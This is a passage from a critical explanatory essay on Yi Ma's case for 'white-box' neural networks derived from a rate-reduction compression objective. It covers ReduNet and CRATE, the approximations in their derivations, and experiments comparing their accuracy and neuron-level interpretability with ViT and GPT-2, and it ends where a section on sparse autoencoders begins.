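# Yi Ma's case for white-box AI: interpretable by design as a route to trustworthy systems

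## What Yi Ma argues, and on what grounds

Yi Ma is a computer scientist who directs the School of Computing and Data Science at the University of Hong Kong and holds a visiting professorship at UC Berkeley. He trained as a control theorist, became known for his work in computer vision and the study of sparse data, and founded an AI company, Yisheng Technology. He argues that researchers should stop building AI by trial and error and instead derive each part of a system from a mathematical objective stated in advance. He calls such a system a white box, in contrast to the black boxes that most of the field builds.

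### Neural networks and black boxes

Most current AI runs on neural networks, which are programs that turn numbers into other numbers. For example, a network might take in the pixel values of a photograph and output a score for each of a thousand possible labels. It does this in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output, multiplies and adds the numbers according to its own settings, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes on the result. These settings are called parameters, and a large model has billions of them.

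A computer, not a person, sets the values of the network's parameters during training. It runs the network on examples, measures the error in the output, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats these steps many times.

People choose a model's architecture, meaning the kinds of layer and their order. The transformer, the architecture of most current language models, splits its input into tokens (fragments of words, or patches of an image) and alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer replaces the numbers for each token with a weighted mix of the numbers for other tokens, giving more weight to those that match it best. The other kind of layer processes each token separately.

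A black-box model is one whose inner workings nobody understands, including the people who built it. Nothing is hidden from the builders, who can print out every parameter, but they cannot explain what the parameters do together. *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, conceding in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

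A white-box model, in Ma's sense, is a network in which the purpose and structure of each layer follow from a stated mathematical objective. This is narrower than the phrase suggests, because an engineer might know what every layer is designed to do without knowing what the trained parameters have learned from the data or how the whole system will behave on untested inputs. People use the word "interpretable" for all three kinds of knowledge, and much of the confusion about Ma's programme comes from failing to distinguish them.

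### The argument

Ma has made his case in pieces, across papers, talks and a textbook. Assembled in one place, the premises are these:

1. Trial and error with black boxes yields fragile systems. Ma, Tsao and Shum (2022), in *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence*, complained of networks that forget, train unstably and give way to adversarial inputs.
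2. A system that works is not yet a system that anyone understands. Ma pressed this point in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence [Professor Yi Ma]* (2025), a podcast interview that came out on 13 December 2025.
3. People will exploit a black box once it has influence, and what they do not understand feeds both hype and fear. Ma said this in a speech on 12 January 2025.

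In a talk at the Bund Conference in Shanghai on 11 September 2025, Ma concluded that AI must move from black-box systems that depend on trial and error to white-box models based on mathematical principles and closed-loop feedback, according to 古 (2025) in *香港大学马毅指出当前AI仅具“知识”而非“智能”,自我纠错是关键*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

Ma and his co-authors, the neuroscientist Doris Tsao and the computer scientist Heung-Yeung Shum, point to four real engineering faults in neural networks. In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one. Networks also fail on adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to mislead them, often too slightly for a person to notice. In mode collapse, a network meant to generate varied images keeps producing the same few. In neural collapse, the last layer of a classifier keeps an image's label and discards everything else about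 it. The three authors also object to the cost of ever larger models.

Ma and colleagues hypothesize that these troubles come from a lack of systematic understanding, but they do not establish that cause. They say openly that the paper offers a perspective and does not try to justify every claim. A mechanism can be reliable even when nobody understands it. Aspirin, for example, relieved pain for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. The claim that networks break because nobody understands them therefore needs its own evidence, ideally a network that people do understand and that breaks less.

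The scientific complaint is easier to accept. In the interview, Ma compared the history of network architectures to natural selection because many groups try variants, a few designs survive, and everyone copies the survivors without knowing why they succeeded. He had written papers on individual puzzles, such as why very large networks seldom overfit (fit the accidents of their training data and then fail on anything new). Around 2019 he told his students to stop working on such puzzles, because the students were like the blind men who each describe one part of the elephant.

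Ma argues that each layer of a deep network carries out one step of an optimisation, and that this step compresses the data. Suppose the data lie along a line in a space of a million dimensions. If every layer pushes its input closer to the line, extra parameters do no harm, and Ma concludes that such a network will never overfit. His conclusion applies only to networks whose layers compress in this way, and whether a given trained network does so has to be measured.

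Ma also wants designers to reverse their usual order of work by stating their assumptions first and deducing the rest. His example is convolution, which slides one small filter across an entire image. Engineers usually build it in by hand, but Ma told the interviewer that it follows mathematically from the objective of compressing images while treating shifted copies of an image as the same.

The social premise is the only one about harm, and it has the least support. It is a claim about how people behave around opaque technology, and someone could accept it and still doubt that transparency would solve the problem. People exploit systems they understand perfectly well, and a published derivation would help an attacker about as much as it would help an auditor.

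The conclusion also combines two separate proposals, "white box", which describes where a design comes from, and "closed loop", which describes how a system handles its own errors. One could close a loop around a black-box network, or run a white-box network with no feedback. Ma and colleagues credit the closed loop for the more stable and adaptive learning they promise, but the transparency comes from the derivation. *An Informal Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook that Ma wrote with his students and colleagues, reserves "white boxes" for networks whose layers each perform a step of a known optimisation. An experiment in which a closed loop reduces forgetting therefore does not support the claim about transparency.

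### Parsimony and self-consistency

Both proposals rest on two principles, which Ma applies to animals as well as machines. One of them, parsimony, is his answer to what to learn. Raw data contain a huge number of values, but the world that produces them can vary in far fewer ways. Photographs of a rotating pen, for example, have millions of pixels each, but together they trace a one-dimensional curve because a single number, the pen's angle, determines each picture. Parsimony means finding such low-dimensional structure and storing it in a compact, organised form. Ma and colleagues hold that intelligence would be impossible without this structure in the data, since there would be nothing to learn and no basis for predicting anything new.

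For Ma, organisation matters as much as compactness. The length of the shortest possible description of some data, called its Kolmogorov complexity, can't be computed in general, and a code that short would look like a string of random digits in which nobody could look anything up. In the interview, Ma draws a comparison with the brain, which keeps different types of object in an orderly arrangement so that it can retrieve them repeatedly under different conditions. His group turned this preference into a quantity called rate reduction and derived a transformer-like network called CRATE from it.

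Self-consistency is about how to learn. A learned representation must be able to regenerate the observations it came from, so that the system can find and correct its errors. This also limits parsimony, because a summary that discards too much will fail to reproduce the original. Ma likes to cite a line he credits to Einstein, that things should be made as simple as possible but not simpler.

An encoder turns an observation *x* into a compact internal code *z*, and a decoder reconstructs the observation from *z*. An ordinary autoencoder would compare the reconstruction with *x* directly. Ma's version instead passes the reconstruction through the same encoder to get a second code, *ẑ*, and compares *ẑ* with *z*. It compares codes because an animal can access the world only through its own senses. Ma remarked in the interview that everyone takes a picture frame to be rectangular, though hardly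 anyone has measured it.

If the encoder does not capture some feature of the world, the two codes will match even where the reconstruction gets that feature wrong. Training is therefore a game between the encoder, whose parameters change to widen any gap between *z* and *ẑ*, and the decoder, whose parameters change to close it. The game ends when the encoder can no longer distinguish the reconstruction from the original.

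Ma told the interviewer that his group has proved, for an idealised case, that a match between the codes guarantees a match with the world. In that case, the data lie on a mixture of flat subspaces whose dimension is low enough relative to the capacity of the senses. He believes the same holds for general data, but said that they do not yet know. The textbook's opening chapter more confidently describes the necessary conditions as "rather mild", but the interview is probably the safer guide.

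Ma's reason for expecting such systems to be more reliable comes from control theory, his first field. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour whatever the temperature of the room. A thermostat closes the loop by switching the heater on when the room gets too cold. Ma sees pre-trained models as open-loop. In *Open Problems and Directions about Intelligence*, the last chapter of the textbook, he and his co-authors argue that no pre-trained model, however large, can guarantee that what it has learned is correct or complete, and that it has no mechanism for revising itself when its predictions turn out wrong. People do the revising by evaluating models, selecting among them and training them further, which the chapter calls "artificial selection". A closed-loop system would use the difference between prediction and observation to update itself. Ma and his co-authors write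 that open-ended models are for a closed world, however large, and closed-loop systems are for an open world, however small.

"Reliable" here means accurate in prediction and quick to recover from mistakes. Continuous self-revision can help with both, but it makes a system harder to certify because the system keeps changing after it passes its tests. Self-correction also depends on having the right target, just as a thermostat depends on the temperature it is set to. The loop Ma describes compares codes with codes, which keeps the system's model of the world accurate, but it doesn't compare what the system does with what people want from it.

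### Knowledge without intelligence

Ma's most quotable claim is that present AI has knowledge but not intelligence. At the Bund Conference, 古 reports, he described large models as static stores of knowledge that cannot understand their own contents, and he traced their hallucinations and lapses of basic logic to this. By intelligence he means the ability to examine what one already knows, find the mistakes and fix them. The textbook turns this into an equation, in which intelligence is the rate of change of information over time:

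Intelligence(*t*) = d/d*t* Information(*t*)

Under this definition, a model with fixed parameters scores zero however much knowledge it contains, so the definition alone nearly guarantees the claim. A critic could fairly object that such a model still takes in new information during a conversation or long task and uses it to correct itself.

Ma also ranks current AI on an evolutionary scale. Life first accumulated knowledge in DNA through mutation and selection, then in individual brains, then in the shared language of societies, and finally in science, with its abstractions and proofs. He places large models at the DNA stage because trial and error shapes them over generations and the individual model inherits the result.

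Part of the claim concerns reasoning. In the closing chapter of the textbook, Ma and his co-authors ask whether memorising differs from understanding, and whether compression differs from abstraction. They leave both questions open, but propose four ascending levels of ability: regenerating learned data, correcting one's knowledge from new experience, creating abstract concepts and applying them deductively, and producing new conjectures and then verifying or refuting them. As a sign that language models ranked low, they noted that state-of-the-art models still struggled to say whether 3.11 is larger or smaller than 3.9.

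That example is outdated. By late 2026, AI systems were settling, by proof or counterexample, problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Work of this kind is hard to describe as regenerating memorised text, and it covers at least the proving and refuting half of the top level. The complaint about self-correction holds up better, since a model can prove a theorem and retain nothing of it in its parameters. But Ma ranks self-correction below deduction, and machines seem to have reached deduction first.

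Ma's descriptions of the project have become more modest. In *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025, he set the goal of "developing systems with true intelligence". For a talk of the same title at ICML, another machine-learning conference, in 2026, he added the qualifier "at least at the level for a predictive and generative memory". The textbook's title has also become more modest. The book came out on 18 August 2025 as *Learning Deep Representations of Data Distributions*, and the new title, as *Preface to Version 2.0* explains, includes "A Mathematical Theory of Memory".

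### How much of the case concerns safety

Ma writes little about the dangers of black-box AI. The 2022 paper argues from robustness, efficiency and understanding, and comes closest to discussing danger when it raises adversarial inputs. In the December 2025 interview, which runs for more than an hour and a half, Ma does not discuss existential risk or regulation, or mention mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out after training what the parts of a network compute. None of the three appears in the textbook's last chapter. He links black boxes to social harm in a few talks, chiefly the January 2025 speech.

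Ma told the interviewer that large models surely learn meaningful things, but that they have so much redundancy that it is difficult to say which part has learned what. In CRATE, by contrast, he says that single components come to specialise in recognisable patterns such as the legs or faces of animals. The derivation alone cannot prove this claim about what a trained model has learned, but experiments can check it.

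Ma's university makes a larger promise in *Prof. Yi Ma Featured on Machine Learning Street Talk* (HKU School of Computing and Data Science, 2025), which presents the book as a foundation for AI systems that are "more interpretable, more verifiable" but doesn't specify what would be verified. An engineer can verify that a layer performs the operation its designers derived. Safety depends more on how the whole system will behave, and a correctly derived network can still learn from its data to do things its owners would forbid.

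## The theory: deriving a network from a compression objective

To derive a network, Ma's group starts with a score for how well a set of vectors is organised. It then picks a standard procedure for raising that score in small steps, and builds one layer for each step.

### Counting bits

Inside a network, each input becomes a vector, that is, a list of d numbers. Put n such vectors side by side as columns, and they form a table Z with d rows and n columns. Its coding rate is

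R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZZ∗), with α = d/(nε²).

This formula estimates how many bits per vector are needed to record the vectors to within about ε. Z∗ is Z with rows and columns swapped, so ZZ∗ is a d-by-d table of how far the vectors spread in each direction. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, det, measures volume, and the base-2 logarithm converts that volume to bits. *ReduNet* (2021), the paper that introduced the first of the two networks below, describes the estimate as filling the region that the vectors span with small balls of radius ε and counting the bits needed to name one ball.

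Now split the vectors into classes, with nⱼ vectors in class j, and encode each class by itself. Rate reduction is the cost of the whole minus the average cost of the classes, weighted by size:

ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) R(Zⱼ),

where Zⱼ holds the vectors of class j and α uses nⱼ in place of n.

If two classes each contain two unit vectors in the plane and ε² = 0.1, then α is 5 for the whole set and 10 for each class. When all four vectors lie on one axis, coding the whole set takes ½ log₂ 21, or about 2.20 bits per vector, and so does coding each class. Coding the classes separately saves no bits, so rate reduction is 0. When the classes lie on perpendicular axes, the whole set takes log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits per vector, while each class still takes 2.20, so rate reduction is about 1.26 bits. When the axes are 60 degrees apart, it is about 1.10 bits.

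A high score therefore means that the set as a whole fills many directions while each class fills only a few. Two classes at opposite ends of the same axis score 0, even though they are trivial to tell apart, because a vector and its negative contribute the same term to ZZ∗. Longer vectors also raise the score, so ReduNet rescales every vector to length 1.

A theorem describes the arrangement of vectors with the highest score. If each class has a known maximum number of dimensions, the space has room for all of them together, and ε is small enough, then each class occupies its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin), perpendicular to all the others, and uses every dimension it is allowed. Neural collapse, which shrinks each class to a point, reduces the number of bits needed to encode the classes separately, but it also reduces the number needed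 to encode the whole, so it doesn't maximise the difference. The theorem doesn't establish whether a given network reaches the best arrangement.

### ReduNet: one gradient step per layer

Gradient ascent raises a score by repeatedly moving the vectors a short distance in the direction that increases it fastest. For rate reduction, each step combines expansion and compression. The expansion uses a matrix E, computed from all the vectors, to push them towards directions that the set barely covers. The compression uses a matrix Cⱼ, computed from class j alone, to isolate the part of a vector that lies outside its class's subspace, and subtracts that part.

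The two example classes start 60 degrees apart. One layer of a ReduNet takes a step of size 0.5 and rescales the vectors to length 1, which increases the angle between the classes to about 72 degrees and rate reduction from 1.10 to 1.20 bits. The next layer computes a new E and new Cⱼ from the moved vectors and takes another step.

The calculation requires knowing each vector's class, but a new photograph has no label. ReduNet estimates the class by applying every Cⱼ to the vector and measuring what remains. In the 60-degree example, the remainder has length 0.48 for the right class and 8.66 for the wrong one. ReduNet then uses softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, to give most of the weight to the class with the smallest remainder.

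The finished ReduNet looks much like a ResNet, a common image architecture in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Unlike a ResNet, it gets both the form of its layers and their parameters from the derivation. A formula computes E and every Cⱼ directly from the labelled training data, one layer after another, without backpropagation (the usual training by repeated error correction). Engineers can fine-tune the result with backpropagation, but they don't have to.

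The ascent can converge so slowly that ReduNet needs hundreds of layers, and every layer requires matrix inversions. Ma's own group concedes that it could verify the network only on small datasets.

### CRATE: compress, then sparsify

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, adapted the objective to tokens, which have no class labels. They replaced the classes with K subspaces of p dimensions each. For subspace k, a matrix Uₖ holds p perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it. Write Zₖ for the tokens projected onto that subspace. The cost of encoding the tokens against all the subspaces is then

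Rᶜ(Z) = R(Z₁) + R(Z₂) + … + R(Z_K),

with p in place of d in each α. This is a plain sum, where ReduNet has a weighted average.

They also added a preference for zeros. Rate reduction stays the same if everything rotates together: turn the two perpendicular axes of the example by 45 degrees and the score is still 1.26 bits, but each vector now has two nonzero entries instead of one. Sparse rate reduction breaks the tie:

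maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries and λ sets how heavily they count. Each CRATE layer works on this in two steps. It compresses the tokens by lowering Rᶜ, and then sparsifies them by lowering λ‖Z‖₀ − R(Z).

The compression step takes the form of attention because the gradient of Rᶜ contains, for every subspace, a table of inner products between all pairs of projected tokens. An inner product measures how well two vectors match, and attention computes the same kind of table. In a standard transformer, each attention head has three learned matrices, which turn a token into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value to mix in, and another matrix combines the heads. In CRATE, each head corresponds to a subspace, and a single matrix, Uₖ, replaces the query, key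 and value matrices. According to the derivation, the Uₖ should also be used to combine the heads.

After attention, a standard transformer has a block called a multi-layer perceptron, which passes each token through two separate matrices with a nonlinear rule between them. CRATE has a sparsifying block there with one square matrix D, called a dictionary. Its columns are patterns, and the aim is to write each token as a combination of few of them. The block performs one round of a classical algorithm known as ISTA:

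new Z = ReLU(Z + ηD∗(Z − DZ) − ηλ).

Here η is a step size. The term in D∗ improves the match between the tokens and their reconstruction from patterns. Subtracting ηλ from every entry then makes the small ones negative, and ReLU sets all negative entries to zero.

### Approximations along the way

The network that Yu and colleagues run is some distance from the objective they wrote down:

1. The coding-rate formula is itself an estimate. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (2025) proposes a closer one and builds a variant of ReduNet on it. For the four vectors on one axis, the exact rate for bell-curve data would be 1.66 bits, against 2.20 from the formula.
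2. Nobody knows the joint distribution of real tokens, so Rᶜ is only an upper bound on their cost.
3. The exact gradient needs a matrix inverse for every subspace. CRATE's derivation uses the shortcut (I + A)⁻¹ ≈ I − A, where A is the scaled table of inner products. This works when A is small. With ordinary numbers, A = 0.1 gives 0.90 where the right answer is 0.91, but A = 20, the value along each class's axis in the example, gives −19 where the right answer is 0.05.
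4. Softmax then takes the place of the raw inner products. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, the current version of the textbook, explain that the raw table can grow without limit as the number of tokens increases, while the true gradient does not.
5. The derivation assumes that the subspaces together fill the whole space, so that a token's projections add up to the token.
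6. The derived compression step is (1 − βκ)Z + βκ·MSSA(Z), where MSSA is the attention operation, κ is a step size and β = p/(nε²). The layer as built is Z + MSSA(Z). The factor that shrinks the old tokens has gone.
7. A freely trainable matrix W replaces the Uₖ that should combine the heads, because Yu and colleagues found that this made training much faster.
8. The sparsifying block assumes that D's columns are nearly perpendicular, in which case R(Z) hardly changes. The objective calls for a larger R(Z), but the block only tries to preserve it. The block also penalises the sizes of the entries, since counting nonzero entries is hard to optimise.

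Most of these are the usual compromises of applied mathematics. Dropping the shrinking factor and freeing the output matrix are more serious, because both change the operation after it has been derived.

### Do the layers optimise the objective?

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) tested this in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*. They work at Ma's university but are not among CRATE's authors. They sent 196 random tokens through 12 layers of the attention step alone, using the derived output matrix and randomly chosen subspaces, and measured Rᶜ before and after each layer. Rᶜ rose at every layer, which means the step intended to compress the tokens was decompressing them.

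Their explanation uses an approximation of the logarithm. Rᶜ is a sum of logarithms, and near x = 1 the logarithm of x is roughly (x − 1) − ½(x − 1)². The shrinking factor comes from the (x − 1) term and attention from the squared term. Without the shrinking factor, the layer lowers only −½(x − 1)², which it does by making x larger, so Rᶜ rises. Some of the measured rise may come from the tokens growing longer, since the stripped-down layers never rescale them and longer tokens take more bits to encode. The algebra is still a fair objection to item 6.

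Hu and colleagues then reversed the sign of the attention term so that the step would lower Rᶜ as intended. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 76.9% to 81.5%, which supports the theory. But CRATE with its free matrix W reached 86.7%. Keeping the original sign and transposing the output matrix (swapping its rows and columns) gave 85.5%, although the transposition doesn't follow from any gradient step. The version that follows the objective most closely was therefore not the most accurate, which Hu and colleagues list among their study's limitations.

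Complete CRATE models, which include the sparsifying block, did better. With random parameters, they improved the whole objective over roughly the first nine of 12 layers and then worsened it. Hu and colleagues suspect that ReLU does some of the compressing. But training made the objective worse at nearly every layer. In the shorter conference version of their paper, Yu and colleagues report that training helps the layers compress and sparsify. Both findings can be true. Yu and colleagues used a larger image collection and tracked Rᶜ and sparsity but not R(Z), and a layer that lowers Rᶜ can still worsen the total if it lowers R(Z) by more.

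The objective seems to track how well a network generalizes. Hu and colleagues found that, across variants of CRATE, it predicted the gap between training and validation error better than 22 other measures, with a rank correlation of 0.445 (1 would be perfect agreement). Adding it to the training loss helped, though for standard CRATE the gain on CIFAR-10 was only about a tenth of a percentage point. These results come from small models trained on small images.

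Ma's group has since published a fuller derivation in the textbook. Buchanan and colleagues are more open there about the limits of the matrix-inverse shortcut. They call it meaningful only when the tokens have a small norm, and point to layer normalisation, which rescales tokens, as a way to keep the norm small. But although the step they derive includes the shrinking factor, they leave that factor out of the layer, as in the 2023 paper. In the derivation, they neither explain this change nor address Hu and colleagues' objection.

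### What the derivation fixes

According to *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024), which describes a later network in the same line, the optimisation step defines the architecture and training sets the parameters, which need not take the values the mathematics would give them. In CRATE, the theory supplies the order of the steps, the use of a single matrix in place of separate query, key and value matrices, and the intended roles of Uₖ and D. The designers choose the number of layers and subspaces, and backpropagation sets the entries of every Uₖ, W and D.

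For image classification, Yu and colleagues train with the standard loss, which penalises wrong labels. Sparse rate reduction shapes the architecture but does not appear in that loss, so it is not very surprising that Hu and colleagues saw it deteriorate during training. Yu and colleagues argue that the forward pass optimises, while the backward pass fits the subspaces and dictionaries to the data that reach each layer, and will do so under many different losses. That is a reasonable hypothesis about trained networks, but it does not follow from the derivation and needs to be tested with measurements.

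The theory also allows more than one architecture. *Token Statistics Transformer* rewrites the compression term and derives a different attention operation, whose computation grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) unrolls another optimisation method, ADMM, and obtains a network made only of attention layers. Yu and colleagues accept that a part of CRATE can be replaced with another that plays the same role, and that the result still counts as a white box. Such a derivation gives a reason for a layer's form, but there could be equally good reasons for other forms.

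The theory thus specifies what each operator is meant to do, but not what its learned parameters encode. The same derivation applies to a CRATE trained on correctly labelled photographs and to one trained on the same photographs with scrambled labels. In both networks, Uₖ is supposed to span a subspace against which the layer compresses its tokens. What a particular subspace comes to represent, such as dogs' ears or a picture agency's watermark, depends on the training data.

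## The experiments: how well white-box models perform and how readable they are

Yu and colleagues built CRATE from the simplest version of each step in the derivation. Their goal was to test whether it could handle real images and text, not to beat standard transformers. It can handle both, but it usually does somewhat worse than a standard transformer of similar size.

### Performance

For images, the baseline is the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The main test is ImageNet-1K, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For text, Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with Google's BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, and OpenAI's GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next token. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. In the table, M stands for millions of parameters, and lower is better for error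 and loss.

| Task | CRATE | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 70.8% (22.8M) | ViT: 72.4% (22.1M) |
| The same, with features learned without labels | 67.4% (22.8M) | ViT: 75.6% (22.1M) |
| Filling in hidden image patches, error | 0.303 (44.6M) | ViT: 0.267 (143.8M) |
| GLUE average | 74.4 (61M) | BERT: 77.5 (41M), 82.0 (110M) |
| Predicting the next token of web text, loss | 3.37 (60M) | GPT-2: 3.04 (64M), 2.85 (124M) |

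In the shorter version of their paper, Yu and colleagues describe CRATE's performance as "very close" to ViT's. That is fair for the first row, but CRATE improved little as it got larger. With 77.6 million parameters it reached 71.3%, slightly less than a ViT with 5.7 million. The text results are weaker. A BERT with two-thirds of CRATE's parameters performed better, and CRATE's loss of 3.37 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 29 equally likely tokens, compared with 21 for the GPT-2 of similar size.

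Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, suspected that accuracy was limited by the sparsifying block, which has an eighth as many parameters as the multi-layer perceptron it replaces. Their version, CRATE-α, makes the block's dictionary four times wider, uses a separate second dictionary to turn the sparse code back into a token, and adds the result to the old token instead of replacing it. Together these changes raised the ImageNet accuracy of one model from 68.5% to 76.5%. The wider dictionary contributed 5.3 percentage points, the second dictionary 2.0 and the addition 0.7.

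All three changes make the block more like an ordinary multi-layer perceptron. Yang and colleagues maintain that the model is still mathematically interpretable. This is right for the wider dictionary, since sparse coding works with a dictionary of any width. The second dictionary is harder to justify because sparse coding uses the same patterns to find a token's code and to rebuild the token, and a separately trained matrix is not guaranteed to rebuild it.

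CRATE-α nearly closed the gap with ViT on images. After pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, its Large version reached 84.6% accuracy, against 85.2% for a ViT that needs about the same computation per image. On text, a CRATE-α with 120 million parameters had a loss of 3.14, well above GPT-2's 2.85, though Yang and colleagues had to stop training it after 55% of the steps that the original CRATE received.

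The *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) improves efficiency with an attention layer that uses summary statistics of the whole set of tokens instead of comparing them pair by pair. The paper reports performance competitive with conventional transformers on images, language and long sequences.

All of these models are small. The largest that Yang and colleagues trained has 527 million parameters and learned from pairs of images and captions. It classified 72.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on the ImageNet labels. A standard ViT trained with somewhat different settings did better. Other researchers have built ViTs with 22 billion parameters, about 40 times as many. The text version of CRATE-α has 120 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, roughly 1,500 times as many. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their current models. Nobody can infer from a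 model as small as CRATE-α how a white-box design would perform at the scale of today's leading models.

### Compression and sparsity, layer by layer

Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet pictures through a trained CRATE model to check whether its layers work as intended. At each layer they recorded Rᶜ, a measure of the bits needed to encode the tokens against the layer's subspaces, and the share of entries that were not zero. Both fell through most of the network, but the share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the classifier that follows it. Untrained networks did much worse on both measures, and networks with more layers tended to do better. The learned subspaces were also roughly perpendicular, as the derivation assumes.

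This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Rᶜ depends on each layer's own subspaces as well as on the tokens. If Rᶜ falls between the fifth and sixth layers, the tokens may have become more compact, or the sixth layer's subspaces may fit them better. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring Rᶜ before and after each attention step. They found that it rose, though their subspaces were random rather than learned.

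The falling curves would also mean little if an ordinary transformer produced them too. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2025) compared the sparsity of activations in CRATE and GPT-2, an ordinary transformer. Early in training, CRATE's activations became sparser from one layer to the next. GPT-2's did not at any stage, which suggests that CRATE's design has an effect. But the pattern faded as training went on, and Bai and Ma suspect that CRATE overfitted to next-token prediction.

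CRATE's activations were also less sparse than GPT-2's, which is odd for a model designed to be sparse. Bai and Ma reply that the GPT-2 figure describes a hidden layer whose output the model adds to a dense vector, while the CRATE figure describes the representation itself. This is only partly convincing, because their version of CRATE multiplies the sparse code by the dictionary before passing it on, so the next layer also receives a dense vector.

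### Objects in the attention maps

These measurements don't show what CRATE has learned about the world. To find that out, Ma's group studies its models after training, much as other researchers study black boxes. Yu and colleagues call this part of their work "post hoc interpretability". They knew from the derivation what an attention head is for, but they had to look at pictures to learn that one head responds to legs.

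Their best-known result concerns segmentation, the separation of objects from their background. They trained CRATE and ViT to classify the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K, without giving either network the objects' locations. Then they mapped how much weight each network gave to each patch when summarizing an image. The heavily weighted patches tended to cover the main object in CRATE but not in ViT.

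Yu and colleagues measured this with MaskCut, which extracts object outlines from a network's features without further training. They ran it on 5,000 photographs and scored the outlines by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. CRATE scored 1.0 and ViT 0.4. Yang and colleagues later got 1.4 from CRATE-α. Both CRATE models beat ViT, but all three scores are very low.

The result also depends on how the networks are trained. DINO trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. With DINO, ViT scored 1.8 and CRATE stayed at 1.0. Changing the training method therefore raised the black-box ViT's score more than switching to the white-box architecture did under ordinary training.

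Ma's claim that single components specialise in legs or faces comes from the same paper. Yu and colleagues looked at a picture of a horse, chose four attention heads that seemed meaningful, and checked them on other animals. The heads still picked out legs, bodies, faces and ears. Because the researchers chose them by eye, it is hard to know how typical these heads are.

### Readable neurons in a language model

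Bai and Ma ran the most direct test of whether white-box design makes a model easier to read. They widened CRATE's dictionary to four times the length of a token, so that in their larger models each token of 768 numbers gets a code of 3,072. The block starts with a code of all zeros, runs two rounds of ISTA, the sparsifying algorithm from the derivation, and then multiplies the code by the dictionary to produce the token for the next layer. They also masked the attention so that each token's update uses no information from later tokens.

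Each number in the code counts as one neuron. Bai and Ma compared these neurons with the same number of neurons in GPT-2-style models that they trained on the same text. Training used 100 billion tokens for most model sizes and 160 billion for the largest. The models had one to 12 layers. At 12 layers, CRATE had 81 million parameters and GPT-2 had 124 million.

The scoring method comes from OpenAI and uses two other language models. The first takes excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what activates the neuron, such as "dates". The second is given only this description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over neurons.

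Bai and Ma used three versions of the test. "Top-and-random" mixes the excerpts that activate a neuron most with random ones, and "random-only" uses only random excerpts. Anthropic's version uses snippets of only eight tokens, which favours neurons that are rarely active. Each cell gives CRATE's score and then GPT-2's.

| Layers | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
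| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 at every size except one layer, where GPT-2 scored higher on all three tests. The paper's headline gain of 103% comes from the random-only test at six layers. At 12 layers, the gain was 92% on that test, but only 7% on top-and-random and 3% on Anthropic's version. Since a perfect description would score 100, most neurons in both kinds of model remain largely unexplained.

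The result depends partly on the model that makes the predictions. Bai and Ma mostly used LLaMA-2-7B to save money, and they report that the larger LLaMA-2-70B leads to the same conclusions. But in their top-and-random figures, CRATE's average lead shrank with the larger model from 3.4 points to 0.2 at two layers and from 4.6 to 1.6 at three. At six layers it hardly changed.

CRATE is more readable than GPT-2 but makes worse predictions. Its loss was 4.06 against GPT-2's 3.83 with one layer, 3.55 against 3.23 with two, and 3.46 against 3.11 with three. CRATE's layers have about half as many parameters as GPT-2's, which may explain some of the gap. Bai and Ma suspect that the sparsity itself also contributes.

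Bai and Ma checked whether CRATE is more readable just because it is a worse model by scoring their 12-layer CRATE halfway through training and again at the end. They report that its loss fell from 2.38 to 2.29 while its readability rose slightly, from 6.6 to 6.8. The 12-layer CRATE also beat a six-layer GPT-2 with the same number of parameters on all three tests. These checks make the simplest alternative explanations less likely, but they do not separate the effect of the derivation from the effect of sparsity. Testing that would require training an ordinary GPT-2 to produce sparser activations and seeing whether it became just as readable.

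#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

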